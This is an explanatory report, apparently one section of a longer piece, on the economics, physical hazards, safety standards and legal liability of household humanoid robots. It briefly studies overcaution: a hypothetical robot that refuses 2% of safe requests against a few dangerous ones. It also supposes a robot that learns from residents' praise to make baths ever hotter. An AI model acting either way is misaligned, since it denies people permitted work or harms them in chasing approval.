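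The second set, announced in October 2025, goes much further. Under China's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), even companies outside China would need Chinese approval to export certain goods containing traces of Chinese rare earths. China suspended these rules for a year in November 2025. On 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension, but only until 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Global Trade Alert's *China* page confirms that the extension covers Notice 61. Companies planning next year's production therefore don't know which rules will apply after that date.

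The April rules have an exemption that may favour Chinese robot makers. Electronic components and products made from the magnets need no licence, according to the law firm Pillsbury's *China suspends export controls*. If a finished joint motor qualifies, an American company could import one without a licence, but to build its own, it would need its supplier to get a licence for the magnets. Humanoid.guide (2026) estimates that China assembles 55% of actuator modules and makes 42% of harmonic drives, a compact kind of gearbox, with a cost advantage of 30–70%. At that advantage, a set of actuators that costs $4,000 in China would cost about $5,700 to $13,300 elsewhere.

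A maker can reduce its exposure to the April rules by keeping its motors cool, since cooler magnets need less dysprosium, and magnets with none of the seven elements fall outside the rules. After China restricted exports in 2010, Japanese companies and the government together cut the country's demand for rare earths by 30%.

### What an hour of work costs

Suppose that a household robot costs $P$, lasts $L$ years and does $h$ hours of useful work a year. The hardware cost per useful hour is

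$$c = \frac{P}{L\,h}$$

A $20,000 robot that lasts three years and works 1,000 hours a year costs $6.67 an hour. That is cheaper than human help in most rich countries, but 1,000 hours a year is nearly three hours of useful work every day. A small household may not have that much work the robot can do.

| Useful hours a year | Per day | Cost per hour over three years | Over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
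| 1,000 | 2 h 44 min | $6.67 | $4.00 |
| 500 | 1 h 22 min | $13.33 | $8.00 |
| 200 | 33 min | $33.33 | $20.00 |

At 200 hours a year, the family would pay $33.33 an hour, and many could hire a cleaner for less. Repairs make the difference wider. A repair bill of $1,000 a year adds $1 an hour at 1,000 hours and $5 at 200. (The costs of supervision and liability, which later sections cover, come on top.)

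An hour of robot work may also be worth less than an hour of human work. If the robot takes twice as long as a person to fold a basket of laundry, each hour it saves its owner costs $13.33 at 1,000 hours a year and $66.67 at 200. Faster policies therefore reduce the hardware cost per chore without changing the hardware. Cheaper production would also reduce it. At Unitree's production cost of $9,000, a robot working 1,000 hours a year would cost $3 per hour worked.

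All this gives workplaces an advantage. A hotel laundry could keep a robot busy for 4,000 hours a year, and even if it wore out after 18 months, the hardware would cost only $3.33 an hour.

### One robot or several appliances?

It is hard for a general-purpose robot to do a household appliance's job at a lower cost. If a robot vacuum costs $500 and runs for 250 hours a year over four years, it costs 50 cents an hour. Even at 1,000 hours a year, the $20,000 robot costs 13 times as much per hour. It also has two arms, and perhaps two legs, that are hardly needed for vacuuming.

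The general-purpose robot compares better on cost with machines that need arms of their own. A laundry folder with two $3,000 arms fixed to a table would cost $7,500, assuming $1,500 for the cameras, computer and frame. If it folds for 150 hours a year over three years, each hour costs $16.67. The $20,000 robot matches that over the same period if it does 400 useful hours of work a year, or about eight hours a week, and folds as fast. The folder is cheaper for a family that only wants its laundry folded, because the robot would work fewer hours than that.

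Once a family owns a general-purpose robot, each extra chore costs very little. NEO draws about 210 watts on average, so an hour of work costs around 4 cents in electricity at 20 cents a kilowatt-hour, plus some wear. Few people would pay $7,500 for a machine that only puts toys back on a shelf, but a robot already in the house could do it for little more than the cost of electricity. This is the best economic argument for a general-purpose robot, but it holds only if the software can do the extra chores.

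A general-purpose robot wouldn't make most existing appliances redundant. It could wash plates in the sink, but a dishwasher does that without using up the robot's time, and the family mainly wants somebody to load and empty it. Separate machines can also run at once, and if one breaks, the others keep working, whereas a broken robot can't do any of its chores until somebody repairs it. A family that can afford a robot would probably do best to keep its $500 vacuum, which can clean the floor while the robot folds the laundry.

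## How can a household robot injure someone, and what must its maker show?

A robot vacuum can trip someone, but it is too light and weak to do much worse. A robot that lifts laundry baskets, carries kettles and reaches high shelves can hurt people in many more ways. An emergency stop, the usual remedy for a dangerous robot in a factory, deals with only some of the hazards in a home.

| Hazard | Example | Does stopping the robot help? |
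|---|---|---|
| Impact | A moving hand hits a child's face | Yes, if it stops early enough |
| Crushing | The robot's elbow closes on a finger | Only if the joint also lets go |
| Falling | The robot topples on to somebody | No, and stopping may cause the fall |
| Heat and fire | The battery catches fire | Hardly, because the battery keeps burning |
| Dropped or misused objects | The robot spills a pan of hot oil | It depends on what the robot is holding |
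| Wrong decisions about safe tasks | The robot runs a bath that is far too hot | Only if somebody notices in time |
| Hacking | An attacker takes control of the arms | Only if the attacker can't override the stop |

A maker can reduce impact, crushing and falls by building a lighter or slower robot, but this does not address dangers such as an unsafe bath. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies of humanoid safety and found that most concentrate on physical safety, with fewer on cybersecurity or standards.

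### How much energy a robot carries

An object of mass $m$ moving at speed $v$ has kinetic energy

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$$

The table compares a car with a 60 kg robot. The robot's running speed, hand speed and battery size are the figures 1X lists for NEO, and the 2 kg combined mass of a hand and forearm is an assumption.

| Source of energy | Joules |
|---|---|
| 2,000 kg car at 13.4 m/s (about 48 km/h) | 180,000 |
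| 60 kg robot walking at 1 m/s | 30 |
| The same robot running at 6.2 m/s | 1,150 |
| The same robot falling, with its centre of mass dropping 0.8 m | 470 |
| 2 kg hand and forearm moving at 8 m/s | 64 |
| Mug of tea cooling from 90°C to 35°C | 57,000 (heat) |
| Fully charged 842 watt-hour battery | 3,000,000 |

The car carries 6,000 times as much kinetic energy as the walking robot, which is a good reason to expect household robots to kill far fewer people than cars do. But the robot releases about 16 times as much energy when it falls over as it carries when walking, so making it walk more slowly does little to reduce the harm from a fall, the worst its body can do. One fast-moving arm can also carry more energy than the whole robot does at walking pace.

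The tea and the battery show the limits of comparing hazards by their energy. A mug of tea holds almost a third as much energy as the moving car, yet people carry tea round the house all day, and it only becomes dangerous when it reaches somebody's skin.

### Why the same energy can bruise or break

When a robot hits somebody, part of its energy goes into pushing the person away, and only the rest can deform the body. If the robot has mass $m_r$ and the person $m_p$, the energy available to do damage is at most

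$$E_{\text{damage}} = \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{m_r m_p}{m_r+m_p}\,v^2$$

A 60 kg robot walking at 1 m/s has 30 joules of kinetic energy. If it hits a 15 kg toddler who is free to move, 6 of those joules are available to cause injury, but if the toddler is standing against a wall, all 30 are.

The average force is roughly the energy divided by the distance over which the contact absorbs it. At 6 joules, thick padding that compresses by 3 cm keeps the force to about 200 newtons, while a hard shell that gives by 3 mm produces about 2,000. The contact area also matters because it determines the pressure. A force of 100 newtons spread over a 50 cm² palm is a firm push, but the same force through a 0.1 cm² corner produces 500 times the pressure.

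A robot arm can crush a finger with hardly any kinetic energy. A joint with 40 newton-metres of torque, like the one in the earlier gearbox example, can push with 80 newtons at half a metre from the joint, but with 800 newtons at 5 cm, about the weight of an 80 kg person. A finger caught in the elbow would receive that force even if the arm were moving very slowly, so covering the joint protects against crushing better than limiting its speed.

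Engineers faced these problems with collaborative robots, industrial arms that work beside people without a fence. The technical specification ISO/TS 15066 limits force and pressure, and treats a brief impact differently from clamping. The limits draw on research into pain, which depends on how long the contact lasts and on the size and shape of the object touching the skin. To check an arm, an engineer can press or swing it against a measuring device at the places where it might hit somebody.

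These checks work well when the arm keeps the same tool and job, but a household robot changes its tool every few minutes. A hand that passes the test when empty may fail it when holding a fork, at the same speed and force. The limits also come from research on adults in workplaces, so they are a poor guide to what is safe for a toddler.

### Why cutting the power can make things worse

A humanoid robot may lose its balance when an engineer cuts its power, whereas an arm bolted to a bench usually stays put once its brakes engage. ISO uses the term "actively controlled stability" for robots that need constant control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power".

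A simple model shows how fast this happens. Treat the robot as a stiff, uniform rod of height $L$ that pivots at its feet. If it starts with a lean of $\theta_0$, the time it takes to reach a larger lean $\theta$ is roughly

$$t \approx \sqrt{\frac{2L}{3g}}\;\ln\frac{2\theta}{\theta_0}$$

A robot 1.7 metres tall with a lean of 1° takes about 1.6 seconds to reach 60°. Its head then hits the floor at $\sqrt{3gL}$, or about 7 m/s. An alert adult might step aside in that time, but a toddler or somebody with a walking frame probably would not. (A real robot's knees may buckle, which makes the fall quicker but brings the body down closer to its feet.)

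A better emergency stop works in stages. The robot freezes or slows its hands, puts down anything dangerous, sits or kneels, and only then switches off its motors. But the motors, sensors and software must keep working for a few seconds after something has gone wrong. If the fault is in the battery or the balance controller, the robot may be unable to carry out any of these steps.

### The lawsuit against Figure

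Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, sued the company on 21 November 2025 in a federal court in California, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He alleges that Figure fired him days after he raised safety concerns with its executives.

Gruendel says he tested impacts from the Figure 02 humanoid and measured them at twenty times the threshold of pain, according to Landymore's *Whistleblower Says He Was Fired for Warning Execs*. He estimated the force at more than twice what it takes to fracture an adult's skull. He also says that a malfunctioning robot punched a refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee and leaving a quarter-inch-deep gash in the steel door.

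Gruendel also says he wrote a safety roadmap that Figure showed to investors, and that the chief engineer, Kyle Edelberg, then gutted it. According to *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*, the complaint also alleges that Figure dropped a certification for the emergency stop, and that employees stood close to robots without the required barriers or training. Gruendel says the robots could not reliably sense people nearby when Figure was turning towards homes.

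Figure denies the allegations. A spokesperson told CNBC that the company had dismissed Gruendel for "poor performance" and would discredit his "falsehoods" in court. According to the complaint, he had received a pay rise and a good review weeks before his dismissal, and Figure's stated reason was a "change in business direction". If documents confirm this, they would weaken Figure's explanation but would not establish that its robots were unsafe. In a public post in June 2025, Gruendel had praised Figure's "safety-forward approach", but the post was mainly about the battery, not the force of the robot's arms.

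The force figures are hard to interpret without knowing the contact area, the duration and whether the target could move. They also concern Figure 02, which had worked in a BMW factory, not the newer Figure 03. When the suit became public, Figure had not yet filed a response. No ruling or settlement appears to have been reported since, so the claims remain untested in court.

A company can settle some disputes of this kind by publishing the methods and results of its impact tests. Outsiders could then compare the results with the contact limits, and neither side would have to rely on an engineer's memory.

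### Which safety standard applies?

The same humanoid may fall under one standard in a factory and another in a care home. Its maker or buyer therefore has to define where the robot will work, what it will do and who will be around it before choosing a standard (Le Fil Robotique, *Robots humanoïdes*, 2026).

| Standard | What it covers | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218-1 | Industrial robots, away from the public | New edition published in 2025 |
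| ISO 13482 | Service robots in personal and commercial use | 2014 edition current; revision in final approval in September |
| ISO 25785-1 | Balancing robots in workplaces closed to the public | Draft in September, with no publication date |

ISO (2025) rules out using its standard for industrial robots where children or other members of the public have access, and gives consumer products as an example. Household robots fall under ISO 13482 instead. According to ISO, the revised version sets requirements for service robots based on the conditions in which they touch people, and adds information on functional safety, which is the reliability of the systems that keep a machine safe.

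ISO 25785-1, the new standard for balancing robots, is meant to fill a gap in the rules for factories. According to ISO's proposal for it, the standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing machines, the standard for industrial robots doesn't address the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482 doesn't cover industrial sites. ISO 25785-1 explicitly excludes household use, so the most specific work on robots that can fall over applies to workplaces, where employers can train staff and keep children out.

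Missing standards make it harder for a maker to show that its robot is safe, because the maker has to justify its own tests and limits instead of following an agreed list. They don't make it illegal to sell the robot. Peggy Johnson, the chief executive of Agility Robotics, wants the United States to rely on voluntary standards and industry-led safety frameworks. Agility has a commercial interest in that approach, though its engineers know more about falling humanoids than most regulators do.

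### When a safety function learns

The EU's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) sets health and safety requirements for machinery. It applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. It excludes household appliances that fall under the EU's electrical-safety or radio-equipment laws, so the maker of a home robot first has to establish which law governs the robot.

Makers can assess most machinery themselves, but the European Parliament's summary lists six higher-risk categories that an independent body must assess. Two of them concern machine learning: safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", and machinery in which built-in systems of this kind perform a safety function.

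Suppose a robot uses a learned policy to load a dishwasher, and a conventional scanner and controller to stop when a child comes near. The safety function uses no machine learning, so these two categories should not apply, however complicated the policy is. They would clearly apply if the maker replaced the scanner with a neural network that keeps learning from each home.

The usual design lies in between. A company trains a network to recognise people, fixes its parameters and installs the same version in every robot. Intertek (2025), a testing company, points out that the regulation never defines "self-evolving behaviour". The term may cover only systems that keep learning after the sale, or also those that stopped learning before it. Most machine-learning systems in use are of the second kind, so the broader reading would cover far more of them. Monthly updates make either reading harder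 to apply, because a robot with fixed parameters in January may behave quite differently by June.

This gives makers a good reason to keep the safety system separate and simple, as factories already do. But a scanner can't tell that a bath is too hot. If a maker relies on the learned model to prevent scalds, that model has a safety function, even if the maker doesn't classify it as one.

The EU has also changed how its AI Act affects robots. Under a law published on 24 July 2026, the requirements for high-risk AI in machinery will appear only in the machinery rules, and the European Commission must write them, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* by KAN, a German body that represents workplace safety in standards work. IBF Solutions identifies the law as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The requirements for AI that serves as a safety component in other regulated products will now apply from 2 August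 2028, according to the European Parliament. The machinery law itself is not delayed, so a company that launches a robot covered by it next spring must comply with it before the detailed AI requirements are ready.

### One attack, many robots

Hacking differs from the other hazards because it can affect a whole fleet at once. If each of 10,000 robots has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a dangerous mechanical fault on a given day, and the faults are independent, the maker should expect about one a day. A flaw in their shared software could let an attacker reach all 10,000 in the same hour.

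An attacker could steal a household robot's camera images, as privacy researchers already warn about robot vacuums, or make the robot move. The safety case must cover the second threat, because an attacker who can edit the main software can remove a speed limit that exists only there. The robot therefore needs limits in a separate controller that ignores commands from the network, and a stop button that works without Wi-Fi.

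Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of connected products sold in the EU to report severe security incidents and flaws that attackers are exploiting, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026). For industrial robots, the 2025 revision of ISO 10218 added cybersecurity requirements, as *A3 Announces Revises Standard for Industrial Robot Safety* reports.

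The United States took a blunter approach in July, when its communications regulator, the FCC, added foreign-made advanced robots to its list of technologies that pose an unacceptable security risk. New models can't get the authorisation that companies generally need to import or sell them, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Les restrictions de la FCC sur les robots pourraient accélérer le passage* (2026). The rule covers humanoids and robot dogs that can gather detailed information about their surroundings, so it should keep new Unitree models out of the country. It does much less to improve security in general, because an American robot with a badly protected connection is just as easy to hack.

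### Why generality makes proof harder

The maker of a robot vacuum can list nearly everything the machine will do. For example, testing every combination of 10 kinds of floor, 20 obstacles and three levels of light would take 600 tests, or 10 hours at a minute each.

Suppose a robot can perform 20 actions on any of 200 household objects. There are 19,900 pairs of objects, and so 398,000 combinations of an action and a pair. At one minute per trial, trying each combination once would take about 6,600 hours. Trying each one 3,000 times, enough to show a failure rate below one in a thousand by the rule of thumb given earlier, would take about 20 million hours. Most of these combinations, such as putting bleach beside a sponge, are harmless or absurd, but someone has to identify the dangerous ones, such as mixing bleach with an acidic cleaner.

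A maker could test the whole robot in ordinary use instead. By the same rule, showing that it causes less than one serious injury per million hours takes 3 million hours without such an injury. A fleet of 1,000 robots that each work 1,000 hours a year would need three years. If the maker updates the policy every month, the early hours will come from policies the robot no longer uses.

A demonstration does not prove that a robot is safe. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, points out that a polished video shows only what a robot does in ideal conditions. Koetsier also reports that humanoids could start working without fences within 18 months, and that the standards for them are not ready. Erikk Cass of iMerit, which prepares AI training data, adds that homes combine children, pets, clutter and changing light, and that robots need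 to learn from every unexpected failure. His company would profit if robot makers collected more data about rare failures, but the arithmetic supports his claim that they need it.

Physical limits are the most promising way round this problem, because they apply whatever the robot is told to do. If a robot's hand and forearm have a mass of 2 kg and never exceed 1 m/s near people, they carry at most 1 joule of kinetic energy, compared with 64 at NEO's top hand speed. An engineer can test that limit without listing any chores. The robot works more slowly, however, which raises the price of every useful hour. Limits on speed and force also don't stop a robot from serving undercooked chicken, so the maker needs separate evidence about the robot's judgement.

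### Can the robot recognise a dangerous job?

Rachman and colleagues imagine a care home in 2036 where a resident asks a robot to run a bath, "nice and toasty". The request is harmless in itself, but to carry it out safely the robot has to know how hot the water is, that older skin burns more easily, and perhaps that this resident can't climb out alone. Collision avoidance doesn't help here, and Koetsier points out that a robot that has to rely on it made a mistake earlier in its decision-making.

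The manipulation benchmarks described earlier don't measure this kind of judgement, because they score a robot on whether it finishes the job. A robot that put a metal bowl in the microwave when told to would get full marks. Written questions aren't enough either, because noticing a hazard is harder than answering a question about one. A better test would give the robot the same instruction in two rooms, such as "turn on the hob" with a clear worktop and then with a tea towel lying across the ring. The robot would pass only if it did the job in the first room and not in the second.

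How often a robot refuses dangerous requests and how often it wrongly refuses safe ones both matter, because dangerous requests are rare. Suppose a family gives its robot 20 instructions a day, of which one in a thousand is dangerous, and the robot refuses 99% of the dangerous ones and 2% of the rest. These numbers are invented, and they probably describe a good robot. In a year, it would wrongly refuse about 146 safe requests and receive about seven dangerous ones. It would carry out a dangerous request roughly once every 14 years, which across 10,000 homes amounts to about 730 a year.

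The same robot would also refuse 146 harmless requests a year in each home, so only about one refusal in 21 would be justified. Most owners would soon stop taking the refusals seriously and look for a way to overrule them. A maker that lets owners overrule refusals has to decide which ones they can't overrule, and then show that the robot gets those right.

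## Who pays when a household robot causes harm?

Suppose the care-home robot in Rachman and colleagues' scene, asked for a "nice and toasty" bath, fills the tub with water at 55°C and helps the resident in. Water that hot can cause a deep burn in about half a minute. The resident spends weeks in hospital and wants compensation.

No part of the robot broke. The mistake was in its judgement, and at least six parties may share responsibility for that.

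| Party | Its part in the accident | Likely claim against it |
|---|---|---|
| Robot maker | Built the robot and sold it under its own name | Defective product |
| Model supplier | Trained the foundation model that controls the robot | Defective component |
| Firm that fine-tuned the model | Trained it further for care work, including baths | Defective component, or defective product if the firm acted without the maker's consent |
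| Service operator | Leases out the robot and runs its cloud software | Negligence, or a defective digital service |
| Remote operator | Watched through the cameras and didn't step in | Negligence, for which the employer usually pays |
| Owner, here the care home | Let the robot run baths with no staff in the room | Negligence |

One company can fill several of these roles. Figure makes both its robots and the model that runs them, so a person injured by a Figure robot would have fewer companies to sue. When another firm fine-tunes one of Physical Intelligence's models for its own robots, each company can blame the other for an injury.

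### Carelessness and defects

To win a negligence claim, the resident must show that somebody owed them a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person or company would have, and so caused the burn. This may be fairly easy to show against the care home. The UK's Health and Safety Executive advises care homes to keep bath water at or below 44°C, so a British care home without a valve to limit the temperature would struggle to defend itself, whatever the robot did.

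The claim against the remote operator depends on what that person could see. An operator who watched steam rise from the tub and did nothing was probably careless. But one supervising 20 robots without a temperature reading may have done their best with a bad system, in which case the stronger claim is against the company that designed it.

Negligence is much harder to prove against the model supplier. The resident would have to explain what a careful company would have done differently when training a policy with billions of parameters. Strict liability avoids that problem, because the maker of a defective product has to pay for the harm it causes even if nobody was careless. But the resident still has to prove a defect. If the robot had run the bath at 38°C and the resident had slipped on the soap, the robot's presence alone would not make the maker liable.

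US law recognises several kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect makes a unit differ from its intended design, as when a robot has a badly calibrated temperature sensor. A design defect, such as a policy that ignores water temperature, affects every unit. A maker can also be liable for failing to warn if it left out instructions that would have reduced a foreseeable risk.

A warning in the manual might not protect the maker, because the resident probably never saw it. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of US law by the American Law Institute, also rejects warnings as a substitute for a reasonable safer design.

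### The risk-utility test

Most US states judge a design by some form of risk-utility test, which weighs the danger of the design against its benefits and the cost of making it safer. The *Restatement* asks whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk, and whether the product was not reasonably safe without it. In its simplest form, a maker should adopt a safer design if

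$$B < \Delta P \times L$$

where $B$ is the extra cost of the safer design, $\Delta P$ is the reduction in the probability of an accident, and $L$ is the loss if the accident happens.

Suppose that each robot runs 300 baths in its lifetime and that one bath in a million causes a $5 million injury. The expected loss is $1,500 per robot. Suppose also that a $20 waterproof thermometer, with a rule that stops the robot filling a bath above 44°C, would prevent nine in ten of these injuries. This would reduce the expected loss by $1,350 per robot. A jury that accepted those numbers would probably find a design without the thermometer and rule defective.

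The maker could reply that the rule is harder to apply than it looks, because the same robot may need water at 60°C to wash greasy pans and so has to recognise when it is filling a bath. If it often mistakes a sink for a bath, the safer design also makes the robot less useful, which counts against that design under the test.

Even so, a plaintiff can much more easily argue to a jury that a robot should have had a thermometer than that it should have had a better set of 5 billion parameters. Claims over learned policies will therefore probably focus on the safeguards around the policy, where safety engineers also prefer to put them.

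Some states, including California, also allow a claimant to win by showing that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The resident would have a strong case under this test, since almost anyone would expect a robot that runs baths to check the water. The claim against the model supplier is less certain, because US courts have not settled whether software by itself is a product.

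### The European Union's new directive

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the new Product Liability Directive, determines who pays in the EU when a household robot causes harm. It defines software as a product and covers products first marketed from 9 December 2026. (The original text covered products marketed "after" that date, but a correction in May 2026 made the start a day earlier.) The old directive, from 1985, still covers products marketed before then.

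The European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), in the version prepared for adoption, opens with recitals, paragraphs that explain what lawmakers intended. The recitals treat the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer, whether its software runs on the robot or in the cloud. Free, open-source software that doesn't come from a business is exempt. If a robot maker installs a hobbyist's free model, the maker, not the hobbyist, is liable for the model's defects.

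A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people will foreseeably use the product and the particular needs of its intended users. A robot sold to care homes therefore has to be safe for people who have fragile skin and can't climb out of a bath quickly. According to the recitals, foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as the predictable behaviour of children, and a maker can't escape liability by listing every conceivable danger in the manual.

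The robot maker is liable for the whole robot, including components that it installed or allowed others to install. If the model made the robot defective, the model's supplier is liable too. The resident can claim the full amount from either company and leave them to divide the bill. A small software firm can get the robot maker to agree in advance not to recover the money from it, but the resident can still sue the firm.

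The legal position of the firm that fine-tuned the model depends on whether the robot maker consented. A firm that substantially modifies a robot without the maker's consent and then supplies it counts as its manufacturer. A modification can be substantial if it changes the robot's purpose in a way the maker's risk assessment did not foresee, and creates or increases a danger. Teaching a laundry robot to bathe people would very likely be substantial. A care home that did this itself could count as the robot's manufacturer as well as its owner.

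If the robot's maker is based outside the EU, as Unitree is, the resident can also claim from the importer or the maker's authorised representative in the EU. None of these companies can use a contract, including its terms of service, to limit what it owes the resident.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, private property and private data. It doesn't cover damage to the robot itself, and a breach of privacy alone doesn't trigger liability. According to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026), it also ends the €500 deductible for damaged property. That change matters because household robots are likely to break inexpensive items much more often than they injure people.

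### Updates and learning after the sale

A maker can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after it sold the product. Under the European Union's directive, this defence fails if the defect came from software, an update or a missing safety update that was within the maker's control. A maker keeps control for as long as it can send updates, which may be a household robot's whole working life.

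Suppose the robot ran baths safely until an update made it work faster by opening only the hot tap. The maker is liable, even though the robot was safe when it left the factory. If the maker learned of the fault and failed to send a fix, it would be liable for that too. It would have a better defence if it sent the fix and the care home never installed it. According to its recitals, the directive doesn't itself oblige anyone to provide updates, although other laws may.

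A maker may also be liable for behaviour a robot learns in use. A robot might learn from residents' praise that people like hotter baths, and raise the temperature a little each week until it reaches 55°C, without anyone having chosen that temperature. According to the European Union's recitals, a maker whose product can develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm".

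Liability normally ends 10 years after a product goes on the market, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. But under the recitals, a robot that is substantially changed by an update or continued learning counts as a new product from that moment, and a new 10-year period begins. A robot sold in 2025 that learns to run baths in 2027 could therefore come under the new directive.

### Getting hold of the evidence

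The resident still has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them. The companies hold most of the evidence, including the robot's logs, the training records and any internal warnings, such as those Figure's former head of product safety says he gave. Once the resident shows that the claim is plausible, the European Union's directive lets the court order the companies to disclose evidence that is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets and require a company to present its data in an understandable form.

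Courts must presume that the robot was defective in three situations:

- The company fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to.
- The robot breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction caused the injury in ordinary or foreseeable use.

The bath might count as an obvious malfunction, but the maker would argue that the robot did what the resident asked. Even then, a court must presume a defect, or the causal link, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the resident shows that the defect or link is likely. The recitals give machine learning as an example of such complexity, and under them a claimant doesn't have to explain how an AI system works inside. The maker can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

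The rules on evidence conflict with privacy. A maker that deletes camera images to protect residents may also delete the only proof that a nurse, not the robot, turned on the hot tap. If another law requires the robot to keep logs and it can't do so, a court will presume a defect. A court could answer many of the questions about the bath from a log of temperatures and commands alone, which would intrude much less than images.

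### The defences that remain

A company is not liable if it proves that the defect was impossible to discover with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under its control. Under the recitals, the standard is the most advanced knowledge anyone could have had, so a maker can't defend itself by showing that its own engineers never thought of scalds.

This defence looks weak for most robot accidents. Nurses already know that hot baths can burn people, and robot developers publish how often their policies fail on unfamiliar tasks. A maker might succeed if the policy failed in an entirely new way, but it would have to explain why it let an unpredictable policy control hot water.

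A model supplier has its own defence if the fault lay in the robot's design or the maker's instructions. For example, the maker might have told the supplier that every robot would have a thermometer, then left it out to save $20.

The care home's carelessness doesn't reduce what the robot maker owes the resident, although the maker may be able to recover part of the money from the home. The same rule applies when a hacker exploits a flaw that made the robot defective. Only the fault of the injured person, or of someone they are responsible for, can reduce the compensation. If a toddler got into the bath, a parent's failure to watch the child shouldn't reduce the child's claim against the maker.

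### Countries that are late

An EU directive takes effect through national laws, and many countries are behind in passing them. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished doing so. Twelve countries had drafts. Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia and Romania were at an early stage, and the law firm knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

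Germany's parliament passed the law on 8 October, and the government published it on 27 October, according to Januschewsky. Austria still had no government bill on 4 December, five days before the deadline.

A directive doesn't normally create duties between private parties until a country writes it into national law. A resident scalded by a robot in a country that missed the deadline would have to rely on the old national law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can. The resident might also be able to sue the state for its delay. Robot makers gain little from such delays, because they will want to sell the same machine across the EU.

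National laws will still differ in some ways after every country has implemented the rules. Reed Smith reports that Finland will not allow the defence based on scientific knowledge, while Germany keeps it except for some genetically engineered products. Finland and Sweden have also proposed softer wording for "excessive difficulties", which could make it easier for the resident to benefit from a presumption there.

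### The law the EU dropped

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive. It would have helped people prove negligence claims involving AI, mainly by giving them access to evidence and letting courts presume that a company's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal and did so formally on 6 October 2025, according to Touati, Stoliarchuk and colleagues (2026), in *Responsabilité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle défectueux*.

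*Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) links this autumn's renewed calls for the proposal to recent incidents involving AI agents, some of them during testing. The European Parliament debated the subject on 22 October, and the parties that usually support Commission president Ursula von der Leyen split.

Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants a new liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI. She argued that people hold the manufacturer liable if a phone charger explodes. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook.

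*European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission's representative, Jozef Síkela, blamed national governments for the withdrawal. He also said that the AI Act and the new Product Liability Directive cover parts of the problem. Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped negotiate the AI Act, objects that its fines can punish a company without compensating the victim.

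Benifei is right about fines, but the withdrawal matters among the least for household robots. The new Product Liability Directive already treats a robot maker like the maker of van Sparrentak's phone charger, and it already gives the resident disclosure and presumptions. The withdrawn law would have helped more with a claim against the care home or the service operator for using AI carelessly. Van Sparrentak's proposal would also cover harm from a system still in development, which the directive may not cover if nobody has yet put the system on the market or into commercial use.

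### What cars have and homes lack

A person hit by a car can usually get compensation without first working out which of six companies to sue. EU countries and nearly all US states require drivers to have liability insurance, and California requires companies that test self-driving cars to show they can pay $5 million in damages. Police often record what happened, and since 2021 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving.

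The UK has gone further with self-driving cars. Under a 2018 law, the car's insurer pays the victim first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault, including the manufacturer. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also makes a company, the "authorised self-driving entity", legally responsible for how the car drives. While the car is driving itself, the person in the driving seat cannot be prosecuted for offences such as speeding. The government plans to bring the full system into force in 2027.

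A similar law for robots would require one company to accept responsibility before the sale. The resident would claim from that company's insurer, and the six parties could argue about their shares of the liability afterwards.

Without such a system, a case can take years. In 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, ran through a junction in Florida after its driver bent down to look for a dropped phone. The car hit a parked vehicle, killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a federal jury put 67% of the blame on the driver and 33% on Tesla. The jury set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

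The verdict suggests that a robot maker can't rely on a human supervisor taking all the blame, even if the supervisor was plainly not paying attention. How much the maker must pay also depends on where the accident happens. If a Florida jury awarded the scalded resident $5 million and put 33% of the blame on the robot maker, the maker would owe $1.65 million plus any punitive damages. Under the EU's directive, the resident could claim full compensation from the maker.

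In the EU, makers of consumer products must report certain serious accidents to the authorities, and in the United States they must report certain dangerous defects. But police don't attend minor accidents involving household robots. No regulator counts the hours these robots work either, so a list of accidents can't show whether they are getting safer.

### What an insurer would cover

Most of a family's existing insurance was not written with robots in mind. A standard US homeowner's policy includes liability cover, often with a limit between $100,000 and $500,000, so a $5 million claim for a burn would be at least ten times the limit. The policy also excludes injuries to the policyholder and to relatives who live in the house, the people a household robot is most likely to hurt. It might pay if the robot scalded a visiting neighbour, but probably not if it scalded the owner's live-in mother.

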